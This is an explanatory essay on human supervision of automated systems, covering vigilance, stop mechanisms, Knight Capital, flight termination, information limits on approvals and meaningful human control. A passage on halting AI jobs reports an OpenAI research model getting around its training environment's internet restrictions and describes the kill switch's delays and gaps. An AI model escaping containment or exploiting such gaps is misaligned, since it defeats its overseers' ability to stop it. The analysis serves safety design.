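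The operator had been looking at a mobile phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes, including Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one months earlier, and it rarely checked recordings from the camera facing the operator.

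An attentive driver would probably have had time to brake, so the operator's inattention mattered. But the design depended on one person staying attentive while watching a system that usually works, on familiar roads, with little else to do. Laboratory results predict that attention will fail in these conditions. The software also gave no warning during the first five seconds, when the operator could still have acted on it.

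### Countermeasures and their evidence

Breaks are among the best-supported ways to prevent falls in vigilance, since Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour's rest. They do little for complacency, because a rested person may still trust the machine too much. Extensive training can also help people detect signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites an experiment in which people practised a task for several hundred trials, until it was almost effortless, and then performed it steadily throughout the watch. Such training works only for signals that someone can specify in advance.

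Adaptive automation switches tasks between the person and the computer as conditions change. In the 1992 report, 24 people did the joystick, gauge and fuel tasks in ten-minute periods, first by hand, then with one task automated, then by hand again. Automating one task improved their performance on some of the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. They showed no lasting loss when they took the task back. While supervising the automation, however, they reported noticing only half of the small errors built into the automatic joystick control and a quarter of those in the fuel control.

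The timing of the switches may matter less than what the computer does between them. In a dissertation experiment, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people worked with automation for between 0% and 100% of the time. Compared with the level of automation, the share of time had a large effect on how hard the work felt but little effect on awareness or performance. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) includes adjusting people's involvement among 14 rules for designers. The researchers revised the rules with feedback from 21 practitioners, which is evidence that designers can use them, but not that operators perform better as a result.

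Short periods of manual work can also counter complacency. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people do the gauge task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and these people caught more of the computer's failures after it took over again. Bainbridge had suggested that operators maintain their skills by running the plant by hand for part of each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that was impractical. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. Casner's results suggest that pilots also need to practise navigating and diagnosing faults without the computer's help.

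Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge argues that it makes little sense to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

Attention monitoring checks that someone is looking, either by watching their eyes with a camera or by requiring a regular response. Handwritten logs of readings are an old version of it, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without taking them in. Victor and colleagues (2018) found the same weakness in drivers. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably until it headed for an obstacle it could not handle. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still crashed while looking straight at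 the obstacle. Many had expected the car to deal with it. A camera might well have caught the phone use in Tempe, but it cannot detect when a driver who is watching the road trusts the car too much.

Engineers can also remove the need for a sudden takeover. Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time the operator has after something goes wrong. If the plant can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out the problem, a person can shut it down. If it fails within seconds, the shutdown has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make automatic shutdown reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures between these extremes, operators can gain time with a few responses they have practised until they need no thought.

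Level 4 cars follow this approach, and Waymo's remote agents can help them without having to monitor them. This removes the risk of a slow takeover, but the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco showed that stopping can also cause harm. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its automation must either land it or leave it to a pilot who is ready to fly.

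## Starting and stopping as the only human acts

The least a person can do in operating a machine is start it and, if necessary, stop it. People do this with washing machines, and the staff of a driverless metro do much the same with trains. How well the start goes depends on what people have prepared beforehand. Stopping the machine works only if there is enough time to do it and the machine is harmless once stopped.

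### What a start command settles

Pressing a start button can set off hours of work because the plan is already in the machine. The user of a washing machine picks a programme and a temperature, but a designer decided years earlier how long the drum turns and when the water drains. The weekend plans for Perseverance work the same way, since one plan covers three Martian days.

Whoever starts a machine commits it to a goal and to limits on how it may reach that goal. For the washing machine, the goal is a clean load and one limit is the water temperature. For the rover, the limits include the zones it must not enter and the steepest slope it may climb. A driver can correct a badly chosen goal during the run, but someone who can only start and stop the machine has to end the run and begin again.

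Start conditions must be true before a machine will start. A washing machine does not start with its door open. Many rockets stay clamped to the launch pad for a few seconds after ignition while computers check that the engines have reached their proper thrust. If any engine has not, the computers shut them all down. Checks at this point do little harm, because a failed check usually only delays the start.

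A machine also needs protection against starting without a command. If a power cut stops a lathe that has an ordinary on-off switch, the switch stays on and the lathe starts again when the power returns, perhaps while someone is leaning over it to see why it stopped. Builders can prevent this with a magnetic switch that opens when the power fails and stays open until someone presses the start button.

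### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, from the robot maker Universal Robots, lists them, and the company's *Glossary* describes how the first two affect a moving arm.

| Category | What happens to the power | What a moving robot arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path |
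| 1 | It stays on until the arm has stopped, then goes off | The arm keeps to its path as it slows down |
| 2 | It stays on, even after the stop | The arm slows down under control and remains ready to move |

The American standard for industrial machinery, NFPA 79, uses the same three categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

Braking with the motor can stop a machine faster than cutting the power. Suppose a lathe's chuck, the rotating clamp that holds the workpiece, turns 10 times a second. If it slows evenly and takes 30 seconds to coast to rest after a category 0 stop, it makes another 150 turns. If the motor brakes it in 2 seconds in a category 1 stop, it makes 10. But a category 1 stop relies on the motor and its electronics, while a category 0 stop works even if those have failed.

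Category 2 is suitable for a pause, such as when a robot is waiting for its next part. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves the power on and a fault could set the arm moving again.

### The emergency stop

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition, the button should be red on a yellow background where practicable. The colours help a bystander who has never used the machine find the button.

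*A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive* (2001), from the US standards institute NIST, explains the European rules of the time for emergency stops. An emergency stop had to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new hazards. The stop order had to remain in force until someone deliberately released it, and releasing it could not restart the machine. Restarting therefore required a separate decision, which gave people a chance to check the start conditions again.

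According to a European Commission document, the need for quick access affects how many buttons a machine has and where they are, because a split-second reaction may be crucial. A long conveyor, for example, may have a pull cord along its whole length.

Even a well-placed emergency stop button is only a backup. The rules do not treat it as a primary means of reducing risk, according to *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, by the supplier Motor Control Warehouse. If a lathe's chuck is 20 centimetres across and turns 10 times a second, its rim moves at 6.3 metres per second. The rim can wind in 70 centimetres of a caught sleeve, about the length of an arm, in 0.11 seconds. Nobody can react that fast, so a guard has to keep the sleeve away from the chuck.

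### The dead man's switch

An emergency stop works only if somebody presses it, whereas a dead man's switch stops the machine when the person does nothing. Many lawnmowers have a bar that the user must hold against the handle, and the blade stops when the user lets go. Some trains have a pedal or handle that applies the brakes if the driver releases it. A dead man's switch therefore differs from a veto, which lets the machine go ahead if the person is absent.

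The switch detects pressure, which is only a sign that somebody is in control. On 31 January 2003, a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, New South Wales. The official inquiry concluded that the weight of the driver's legs had kept the pedal down. The train entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and left the track. Seven people died, including the driver.

Many railways therefore use vigilance devices, which require the driver to press a button or move a control at intervals. These devices can detect a driver who has collapsed onto the controls, but a drowsy driver can sometimes keep responding. People who work close to a moving industrial robot arm hold a switch with three positions, and the arm moves only while the switch is in the middle one. The arm stops if they let go or squeeze hard, because a frightened person may do either.

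A dead man's switch requires someone to be there all the time, so it is of little use for a machine meant to run alone. But engineers can apply the same principle to a communication link. Many small drones fly home and land if they lose the radio signal, since they would fall if they just switched off their motors.

### What makes a stopped machine safe

A stop prevents harm only if it leads to a safe state, a condition in which the machine can remain without causing harm. For some machines this just means standing still.

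| Machine | Situation after a stop | Safe state | Time needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lathe | The chuck is still | Standing still | Seconds |
| Train | It stands on track that the signals keep clear | Usually standing still | About half a minute from 100 km/h |
| Car on a motorway | It stands in the path of fast traffic | On the hard shoulder or off the motorway | Seconds to minutes |
| Aircraft in flight | It cannot stop in the air | On the ground | Minutes to hours |
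| Nuclear reactor | The chain reaction has ended, but the fuel still produces heat | Shut down, with the cooling working | Seconds for the chain reaction; the cooling must continue long afterwards |

The safe state can also depend on what has gone wrong. In November 1972, a fire broke out in the dining car of a night express inside Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 kilometres long. The crew stopped the train at once, as the railway's rules required, and 30 people died. The railway later changed the rules so that a burning train keeps going until it has left the tunnel.

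The nearest place for a car to stop is often the wrong one, as San Francisco's stalled robotaxis showed, so the car's automation has to keep working until it finds a better place. The same problem can last much longer in an airliner. Some twin-engined aircraft are allowed to fly routes that take them more than three hours' flight on one engine from the nearest suitable airport, so a crew may have to manage a fault for that long.

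A reactor's control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. The decay produces about 6% of the reactor's full heat output just after shutdown and about 0.5% a day later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 24 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but they still needed pumps and electricity to stay safe. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later and knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

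### The time condition

A person can prevent harm by stopping a machine only if

noticing + deciding + transmitting + halting < time until harm.

Noticing lasts from the start of the fault until somebody realises something is wrong. Deciding ends with an order to stop. Transmitting takes the order to the machine, and halting lasts until the machine reaches a safe state.

Which of the four is longest differs from machine to machine. Suppose a train is travelling at 100 km/h and its driver takes 2 seconds to notice an obstacle and decide to brake. The train covers 56 metres in that time. Braking at 1 metre per second squared then takes 28 seconds and another 386 metres. If a curve hides the obstacle until it is 300 metres away, the train will hit it however quickly the driver reacts. Railways therefore rely on signals that keep trains apart, rather than on the driver's eyesight.

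Software may take only a fraction of a second to stop, but a person may take hours to notice that it needs to be stopped. In that case, an alarm that somebody reads could shorten the delay far more than a faster stop button would.

Harm can also build up gradually, in which case even a late stop limits it. The time until harm is then the loss the owner can accept divided by the rate of loss. If a program loses $10,000 a second and its owner can accept a loss of $1 million, the four steps together must take less than 100 seconds.

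### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The times and causes come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the order's findings.

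The program, called SMARS, received customers' orders and divided each into smaller ones that it sent to the exchanges. An old function, Power Peg, used a counter to track the shares already traded and stopped sending smaller orders once the customer's order was complete, which made it a closed control loop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg. This opened the loop, so Power Peg, if used again, would keep sending orders however many shares it had already traded.

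The company was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to begin on 1 August. Its new code reused a marker that had once activated Power Peg. Knight began installing the code in stages on eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On seven servers the marker started the new code, but on the eighth it started Power Peg. The effect of the same start command therefore depended on the code stored on each server.

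Knight had two opportunities to stop the fault, one before the market opened and one after.

| Part of the time condition | At Knight |
|---|---|
| Noticing | From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not generally read such messages when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one account. |
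| Deciding | The company had no procedure for such incidents and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. |
| Transmitting and halting | No automatic control linked the firm's overall limits to its orders. Engineers tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. |

The emails began 89 minutes before the market opened, which was plenty of time to copy the missing code or delay the start if someone had read and understood them. But Knight had not designed them as alerts.

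Knight had very little time to act after the market opened. The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Together these positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades. At that average rate, the account would have passed it in less than a second. A person could not have reacted so quickly, but software could have blocked further orders. The SEC found that Knight had not connected this limit to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. Knight's main monitoring screen did not raise alarms or show the limits, so a viewer had to know them already. The screen's figures also became inaccurate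 when trading was heavy. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

The engineers also made the fault worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the marker started Power Peg on those servers too. They were trying to diagnose the fault before stopping its effects, although disconnecting SMARS would not have required a diagnosis. Staff may have been reluctant to disconnect it because that would have interrupted genuine customers' orders, but the SEC order does not include their reasons.

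If the loss had grown evenly, it would have risen by about $10 million a minute, and a halt after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. The true saving is uncertain because, after the orders stopped, the company still had to close billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions, and prices could move against it in the meantime. As with the reactor, ending the trading system's main activity was not enough to make it safe.

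### What the staff of a driverless metro do

On a metro without staff on board, software starts and stops each train at every station. A train leaves only when its doors are closed and the track ahead is clear. People decide when the service begins, how many trains run and what to do when the normal plan fails. In the control room, they watch the cameras, speak to passengers over an intercom, hold trains at stations and cut the power to a section of track.

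Other staff work along the line. They help passengers who fall ill, free jammed doors and can drive a broken-down train by hand from a control panel that is normally locked. Designers may limit passengers' ability to stop the train. On many driverless lines, pulling the alarm handle between stations alerts the control room, but the train continues to the next platform, where passengers can leave and help can reach them.

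In July 2014, an electrician working at the operations centre of Vancouver's SkyTrain accidentally cut the power to the train control system. The trains stopped, many of them on elevated track between stations. None collided, but passengers grew tired of waiting, forced the doors open and walked along the track. Staff then had to keep the power off until everyone was off the track, reach the stranded trains and drive them manually. Service took several hours to recover.

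A driverless metro thus needs few people while the trains are running and many when they all stop at once. A train can stop without staff on board, but passengers can't safely stay in a stationary train indefinitely, so someone has to reach them.

### Rockets that decide when to stop

A rocket that strays off course can fall on a town. For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched each rocket's position and the predicted landing point of its debris. If that point crossed a line on the map, the officer sent a radio command that shut down the engines or set off explosives on the rocket. Launch staff had long since given up steering, so stopping the flight was their only control after lift-off.

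In an autonomous flight termination system, a computer on the rocket decides whether to end the flight. It calculates the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and compares them with rules that people wrote and loaded before launch. If the rocket breaks a rule, the computer gives the command itself. On 19 February 2017, a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to rely on such a system for an operational launch from Florida.

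The time condition is one argument for the change. If a rocket is moving at 2 kilometres per second and an officer needs 3 seconds to recognise a fault and send the command, the rocket travels 6 kilometres before the command is sent. If an onboard computer needs a tenth of a second, the rocket travels 200 metres. The computer also doesn't need a radio link, which can fail or be lost when the rocket drops below the horizon.

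A person can also be wrong to stop a system when data about it is missing. In May 2017, Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket was flying normally over the Pacific when a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment lost the rocket's data. Safety officials could no longer confirm where the rocket was, so they followed their rules and ended the flight about four minutes after lift-off.

Launch site authorities had several reasons to accept the change. Their officers already followed rules written before the flight, with little room for personal judgement, so the computer took over a decision that people had largely made in advance. SpaceX had carried the system on earlier flights without giving it control, so engineers could compare its decisions with what happened. The system also needs less ground equipment and fewer staff, and it can track several returning boosters at once. With nobody on board,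 a mistaken termination destroys only the rocket and its cargo, which is less serious than the deaths on the ground that a missed termination could cause.

These reasons apply less well to decisions that people cannot write down as a boundary on a map. A quick decision to stop also doesn't guarantee a quick stop. During Starship's first full test flight in April 2023, the onboard system decided almost immediately to destroy the rocket and fired its explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX then strengthened the system.

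### Halting an AI job

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards for research and released models. One of them is Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of receiving a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output also stops if the system itself goes down, much as a dead man's switch stops a train.

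The system controls starting as well. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a researcher must link any job that uses a model as an agent to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe. The job receives an identification number, which the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output. After a halt order, Control Room refuses permission. The order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

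The 35-second figure covers sending the halt order and stopping the run, but not the time taken to notice a problem and decide to act. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its research models got around the internet restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. Thirty-five seconds is about 0.4% of that time. Monitoring software can now send a halt order directly to Control Room, which could shorten the remaining delay if the software recognises the problem.

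ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes a stop that ends only the model's output, while the job's own code keeps running. The job can't get more output from the model, but a script that the model has already started could continue to delete files or send data.

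## What a few choices can decide, and who answers for the rest

Someone who starts a machine and later stops it makes two decisions, while the machine may make thousands in between. Information theory and cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, describe limits on how much so few decisions can control. Philosophers and lawmakers have considered who should answer for the decisions that no person made at the time.

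### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, formulated the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. Variety is the number of different states something can be in. According to the law, a regulator, which may be a person or a machine, can cancel only as much variety in outcomes as it has in its responses.

Suppose a river's current pushes a ferry downstream by a whole number of metres from 0 to 7. A pilot with eight rudder settings, one for each current, can reach the landing stage every time. With only two settings, "straight ahead" and "4 metres upstream", the pilot can land 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres downstream of it. The two settings cut eight possible outcomes to four, and no other pair would leave fewer.

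Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the reasoning. If the regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, the two outcomes will differ. Cancelling every disturbance therefore takes at least as many responses as there are disturbances. In symbols,

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses and V(E) that of the outcomes. These are logarithms, so the subtraction stands for dividing eight by two. *K* is buffering, the variety that something passive absorbs. Some ferries run along a cable stretched across the river, which holds them on course in any current without a decision by the pilot.

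The same page raises an objection to the law. A bacterium can do little more than increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. It succeeds because the same behaviour leads to the same good place from many different starting points, a possibility that the reasoning behind the law rules out.

A stop button is powerful for the same reason. Cutting the power to a lathe stops it, whatever has gone wrong, so the operator can respond to many different faults in the same way. An aircraft's crew has no single response that works for every fault, so they carry a thick book of procedures.

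### What feedback can add

A regulator with many responses also has to know which one to use. Engineers measure that knowledge in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Three such questions can identify one of eight equally likely currents, so the pilot's uncertainty about the current is 3 bits. Information theorists call this uncertainty entropy.

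Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, which they published in 2000, proved a limit on what a controller gains by observing the thing it controls:

reduction in uncertainty with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information about the state.

Each bit that the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. The table applies this to the ferry.

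| Pilot | Information used | Possible landing points |
|---|---|---|
| Has eight settings but cannot judge the current | 0 bits | 8 |
| Has eight settings but knows only whether the push is at least 4 metres | 1 bit | 4 |
| Knows the current exactly but has only two settings | 1 bit | 4 |
| Knows the current exactly and has eight settings | 3 bits | 1 |
| Follows a cable | 0 bits | 1 |

The limit is stricter for machines whose errors grow. Touchette and Lloyd applied it to chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly. If an error doubles every second, the controller needs at least one bit of new information every second to stop it from growing. Over five minutes that is 300 bits, while a person who answers one yes-or-no question in that time supplies at most one bit. People can supervise such a machine with occasional decisions only if it has a fast control loop of its own.

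Entropy measures how predictable a result is, not how good it is. A ferry that always lands 50 metres too far downstream has an entropy of zero. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call limiting entropy a prerequisite for control, not all of it. Their bound covers a single act of control. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) mentions later work by Delvenne and Sandberg that extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions.

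### How much an approval can carry

If a person says yes with probability *p*, each answer carries on average at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

The table applies the formula to the rates at which Claude Code users approve commands and plans, and includes other decisions for comparison. The last row uses Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that ordinary English carries about 1 bit per letter.

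| Decision | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Yes or no to a command, with 97% approved | 0.19 bits |
| Yes or no to a plan, with 61% approved | 0.96 bits |
| Choice of one finished run out of 8 | 3 bits |
| Choice of one finished run out of 1,000 | 10 bits |
| A typed instruction of 200 letters | Roughly 200 bits |

One answer about a plan can carry as much information, on average, as five answers about commands. When a user approves 97% of commands, each approval carries only 0.04 bits because it was expected, while each refusal carries 5.1 bits.

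The true figure can be far below the maximum, because an answer carries information about danger only if it depends on whether the command is dangerous. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and a reviewer refuses 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and 2.9% of the harmless ones. The reviewer approves 97% of all commands, and each answer carries about 0.0015 bits of information about danger, roughly 2% of what a perfect reviewer's answer would carry.

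A person can also let a machine finish a job several times and pick the best result. Choosing one of *n* runs carries up to log₂(*n*) bits, so doubling the number of runs raises that limit by only one bit but doubles the reading. The choice can still be very useful. If each run has a 30% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, at least one of eight will be acceptable 94% of the time. Runs by the same model are rarely independent, though. If the model misreads the request in the same way every time, choosing among the runs won't correct the mistake.

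These figures measure capacity, not importance, because the formula includes the probability of each answer but not its consequences. A yes to deleting a company's database carries no more information than an equally likely yes to renaming a file. A Waymo car drove on after a remote agent answered "No" to its question about a school bus. That answer supplied at most one bit, and deciding whether a machine runs at all also takes one bit.

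A decision can matter most when it carries the least information. If a launch director stops one countdown in 1,000, the decision carries about 0.01 bits on average, but the one refusal may save a crew. Low capacity is therefore no reason to remove a person's veto, but it does limit how much the veto can shape the details of what the machine does.

### Where the other decisions went

A robotaxi passenger who picks one of 100,000 addresses supplies about 17 bits of information. If the car chooses among eight manoeuvres every second for 20 minutes, its 1,200 choices could carry up to 3,600 bits. These numbers are illustrative, but the passenger clearly did not make most of the choices in the ride. The table shows what else determined those choices.

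| What settled the choice | Example | When |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which situations make a robotaxi ask for help | Before the machine goes into use |
| Limits and defaults | The steepest slope a Mars rover accepts; whether a coding agent waits for approval | Before a run, though people can change them later |
| Training data | Which commands an AI check treats as dangerous | During training |
| Surroundings | A cyclist whose approach makes a car wait | During the run |

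An automated system's behavior depends on both its design and its surroundings. The maker of a thermostat decides that the heater comes on when the room is too cold, and the weather determines when that happens. Nobody decided that it would come on at 3:40 this morning. Someone who dislikes the result can change the rule for future nights, but has nobody to question about the choice of 3:40.

Defaults have a large effect because many people never change them. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual users of Claude Code, it changed how much those users review, including users who never opened the settings. Each user could still change the setting, so the company and the user share that decision.

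With trained models, even the rule has no single author. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of success, and training adjusts the model until it scores well. Anthropic's check mistakenly treated "clean up" as permission to overwrite a project's history, though no engineer had written a rule to that effect. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such machines create a responsibility gap. Because their makers cannot fully predict what the machines will do, he argued, it may be unfair to hold the makers responsible, but nobody else is better placed to answer.

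### Choices said to belong to people

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) argues that people must keep two powers, setting the goals of AI systems and having the final say over crucial choices. It proposes letting AI decide routine matters alone, requiring supervision for moderate risks, and limiting AI to supporting people when the stakes are highest, as with autonomous weapons. Decisions about how much risk to accept and whether to begin might also have to stay human, though people have already delegated some version of all four.

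| Choice | What a machine has decided | What people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Claude drew waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives | The destination, and review of the route |
| Acceptable risk | An AI check decides which commands are too dangerous to run | Which commands to block in every case |
| Permission to begin | Metro software starts each train | The hours of service and the number of trains |
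| The end | A rocket's computer decides whether to destroy it | The boundaries that the rocket must not cross |

These cases show that machines can make such choices, but they cannot refute the moral claim that people ought to keep these choices for themselves. In each case, people handed over particular decisions and kept a more general one, which a defender of the moral claim could say was the one that mattered.

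That defence does not fully justify the "final say". Liu and Xu hold that in matters of life and death people must be able to reject or alter what the AI decides. Launch officials write the rules for a rocket's flight termination system, but they cannot count on overruling the computer in flight, and that independence is part of what makes the system safer. Requiring a last-moment human veto would rule out a system that was introduced to protect human life. The requirement makes more sense where people have time to judge and cannot write down the right answer beforehand.

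An organisation can also reserve a choice for people by rule. The US Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of government benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including those on prohibited uses, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a rule with a built-in way to turn it off is not a rule.

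The word "solely" may be a bigger weakness than the waiver. An official who approves every recommendation with a click has arguably not relied solely on AI, even if those approvals carry no information.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and within a year it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states called for such control in a joint statement, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The phrase is appealing partly because it is vague, so governments can support it without agreeing on what it requires.

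The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning in 2018, with two conditions.

- **Tracking:** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** It must be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for it.

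They adapted these from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In Liu and Xu's summary, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons.

Neither condition requires anyone to steer, approve or even watch. A rocket that destroys itself before it can fall on a town may satisfy both, if the officials who wrote its rules understood them. But a person can press the button and still lack meaningful control. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 wanted to stop Iraqi missiles and spare friendly aircraft. The computer's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile did not track that purpose well. It is also doubtful that the error can be traced to the crew, because their training had not covered the system's tendency to misclassify aircraft. It might instead be traced to the people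 who set the criteria or planned the training, if any of them understood how the two would combine.

Herman Veluwenkamp replied in 2022 that the tracking condition is ambiguous, because it could refer to the reasons that actually motivate people or to the reasons that ought to. If a passenger who is late for a flight wants a robotaxi to speed, a car that tracks the passenger's motives would break the limit, while one that tracks good reasons would keep to it. The second reading gives a more attractive result, but it makes it less clear that the control is human, since a machine could follow the right reasons against the wishes of everyone involved.

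Other critics doubt that the idea is ready for use in law. Liu and Xu report that it still has no generally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. That criticism is fair to the slogan, but the two conditions are more useful because an investigator can ask what the machine responded to in a particular accident and who understood it. However, neither condition specifies how much understanding is enough.

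### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone a "moral crumple zone" if they are blamed for an automated system's behaviour although they had only limited control over it. She compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

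One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The crew, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died. Pilot error was part of the cause, but Elish objects to accounts that stop there, because the automation had taken away the pilots' practice and then returned control to them in difficult conditions.

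The Tempe crash partly fits the description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator had been looking at a phone, so the blame was at least partly deserved. But only the operator faced criminal charges, even though Uber had decided how the software would respond to a pedestrian, how long it would delay braking and how many people would be in the car.

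In the Patriot case, by contrast, the US military cleared the crew of negligence, so they did not become a crumple zone, but it is hard to name anyone else who answered for the deaths. Protecting operators from unfair blame does not by itself make someone else accountable.

Whether blame is fair depends on whether the person had the information, time and authority to change the result. Under recent Pentagon guidance, developers remain fully accountable for the security and function of code that AI writes, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That is reasonable if the developers have time to read the code, but if an agent produces more than they can read, they will take the blame for errors they had no time to find.

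### Three legal rules

The EU's AI Act, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 give people quite different roles. All three were in transition in early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI, such as software for hiring | Self-driving vehicles | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
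| The person's role | Overseer, able to override or stop the system | "User-in-charge", able to take control but not driving; or a licensed operator if nobody is in charge | Commander or operator who exercises judgment over the use of force |
| Who answers for the machine | Provider and deployer have duties, but the article does not settle who pays for harm | An authorised company, for the way the vehicle drives | The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon |
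| Status | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Full operation expected in late 2027 | In force since January 2023, with a revision ordered in June 2026 |

Article 14 is mainly a rule for designers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation that uses it. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The article does not require a person to approve each decision. Oversight particularly targets risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements.

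The article also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. There is little reason to expect much from awareness alone, since developers who had heard of problems with AI agents were no more careful in approving their actions. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if two reviewers each missed 86% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did in a different task, together they would still miss about 75%, assuming their mistakes were unrelated. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

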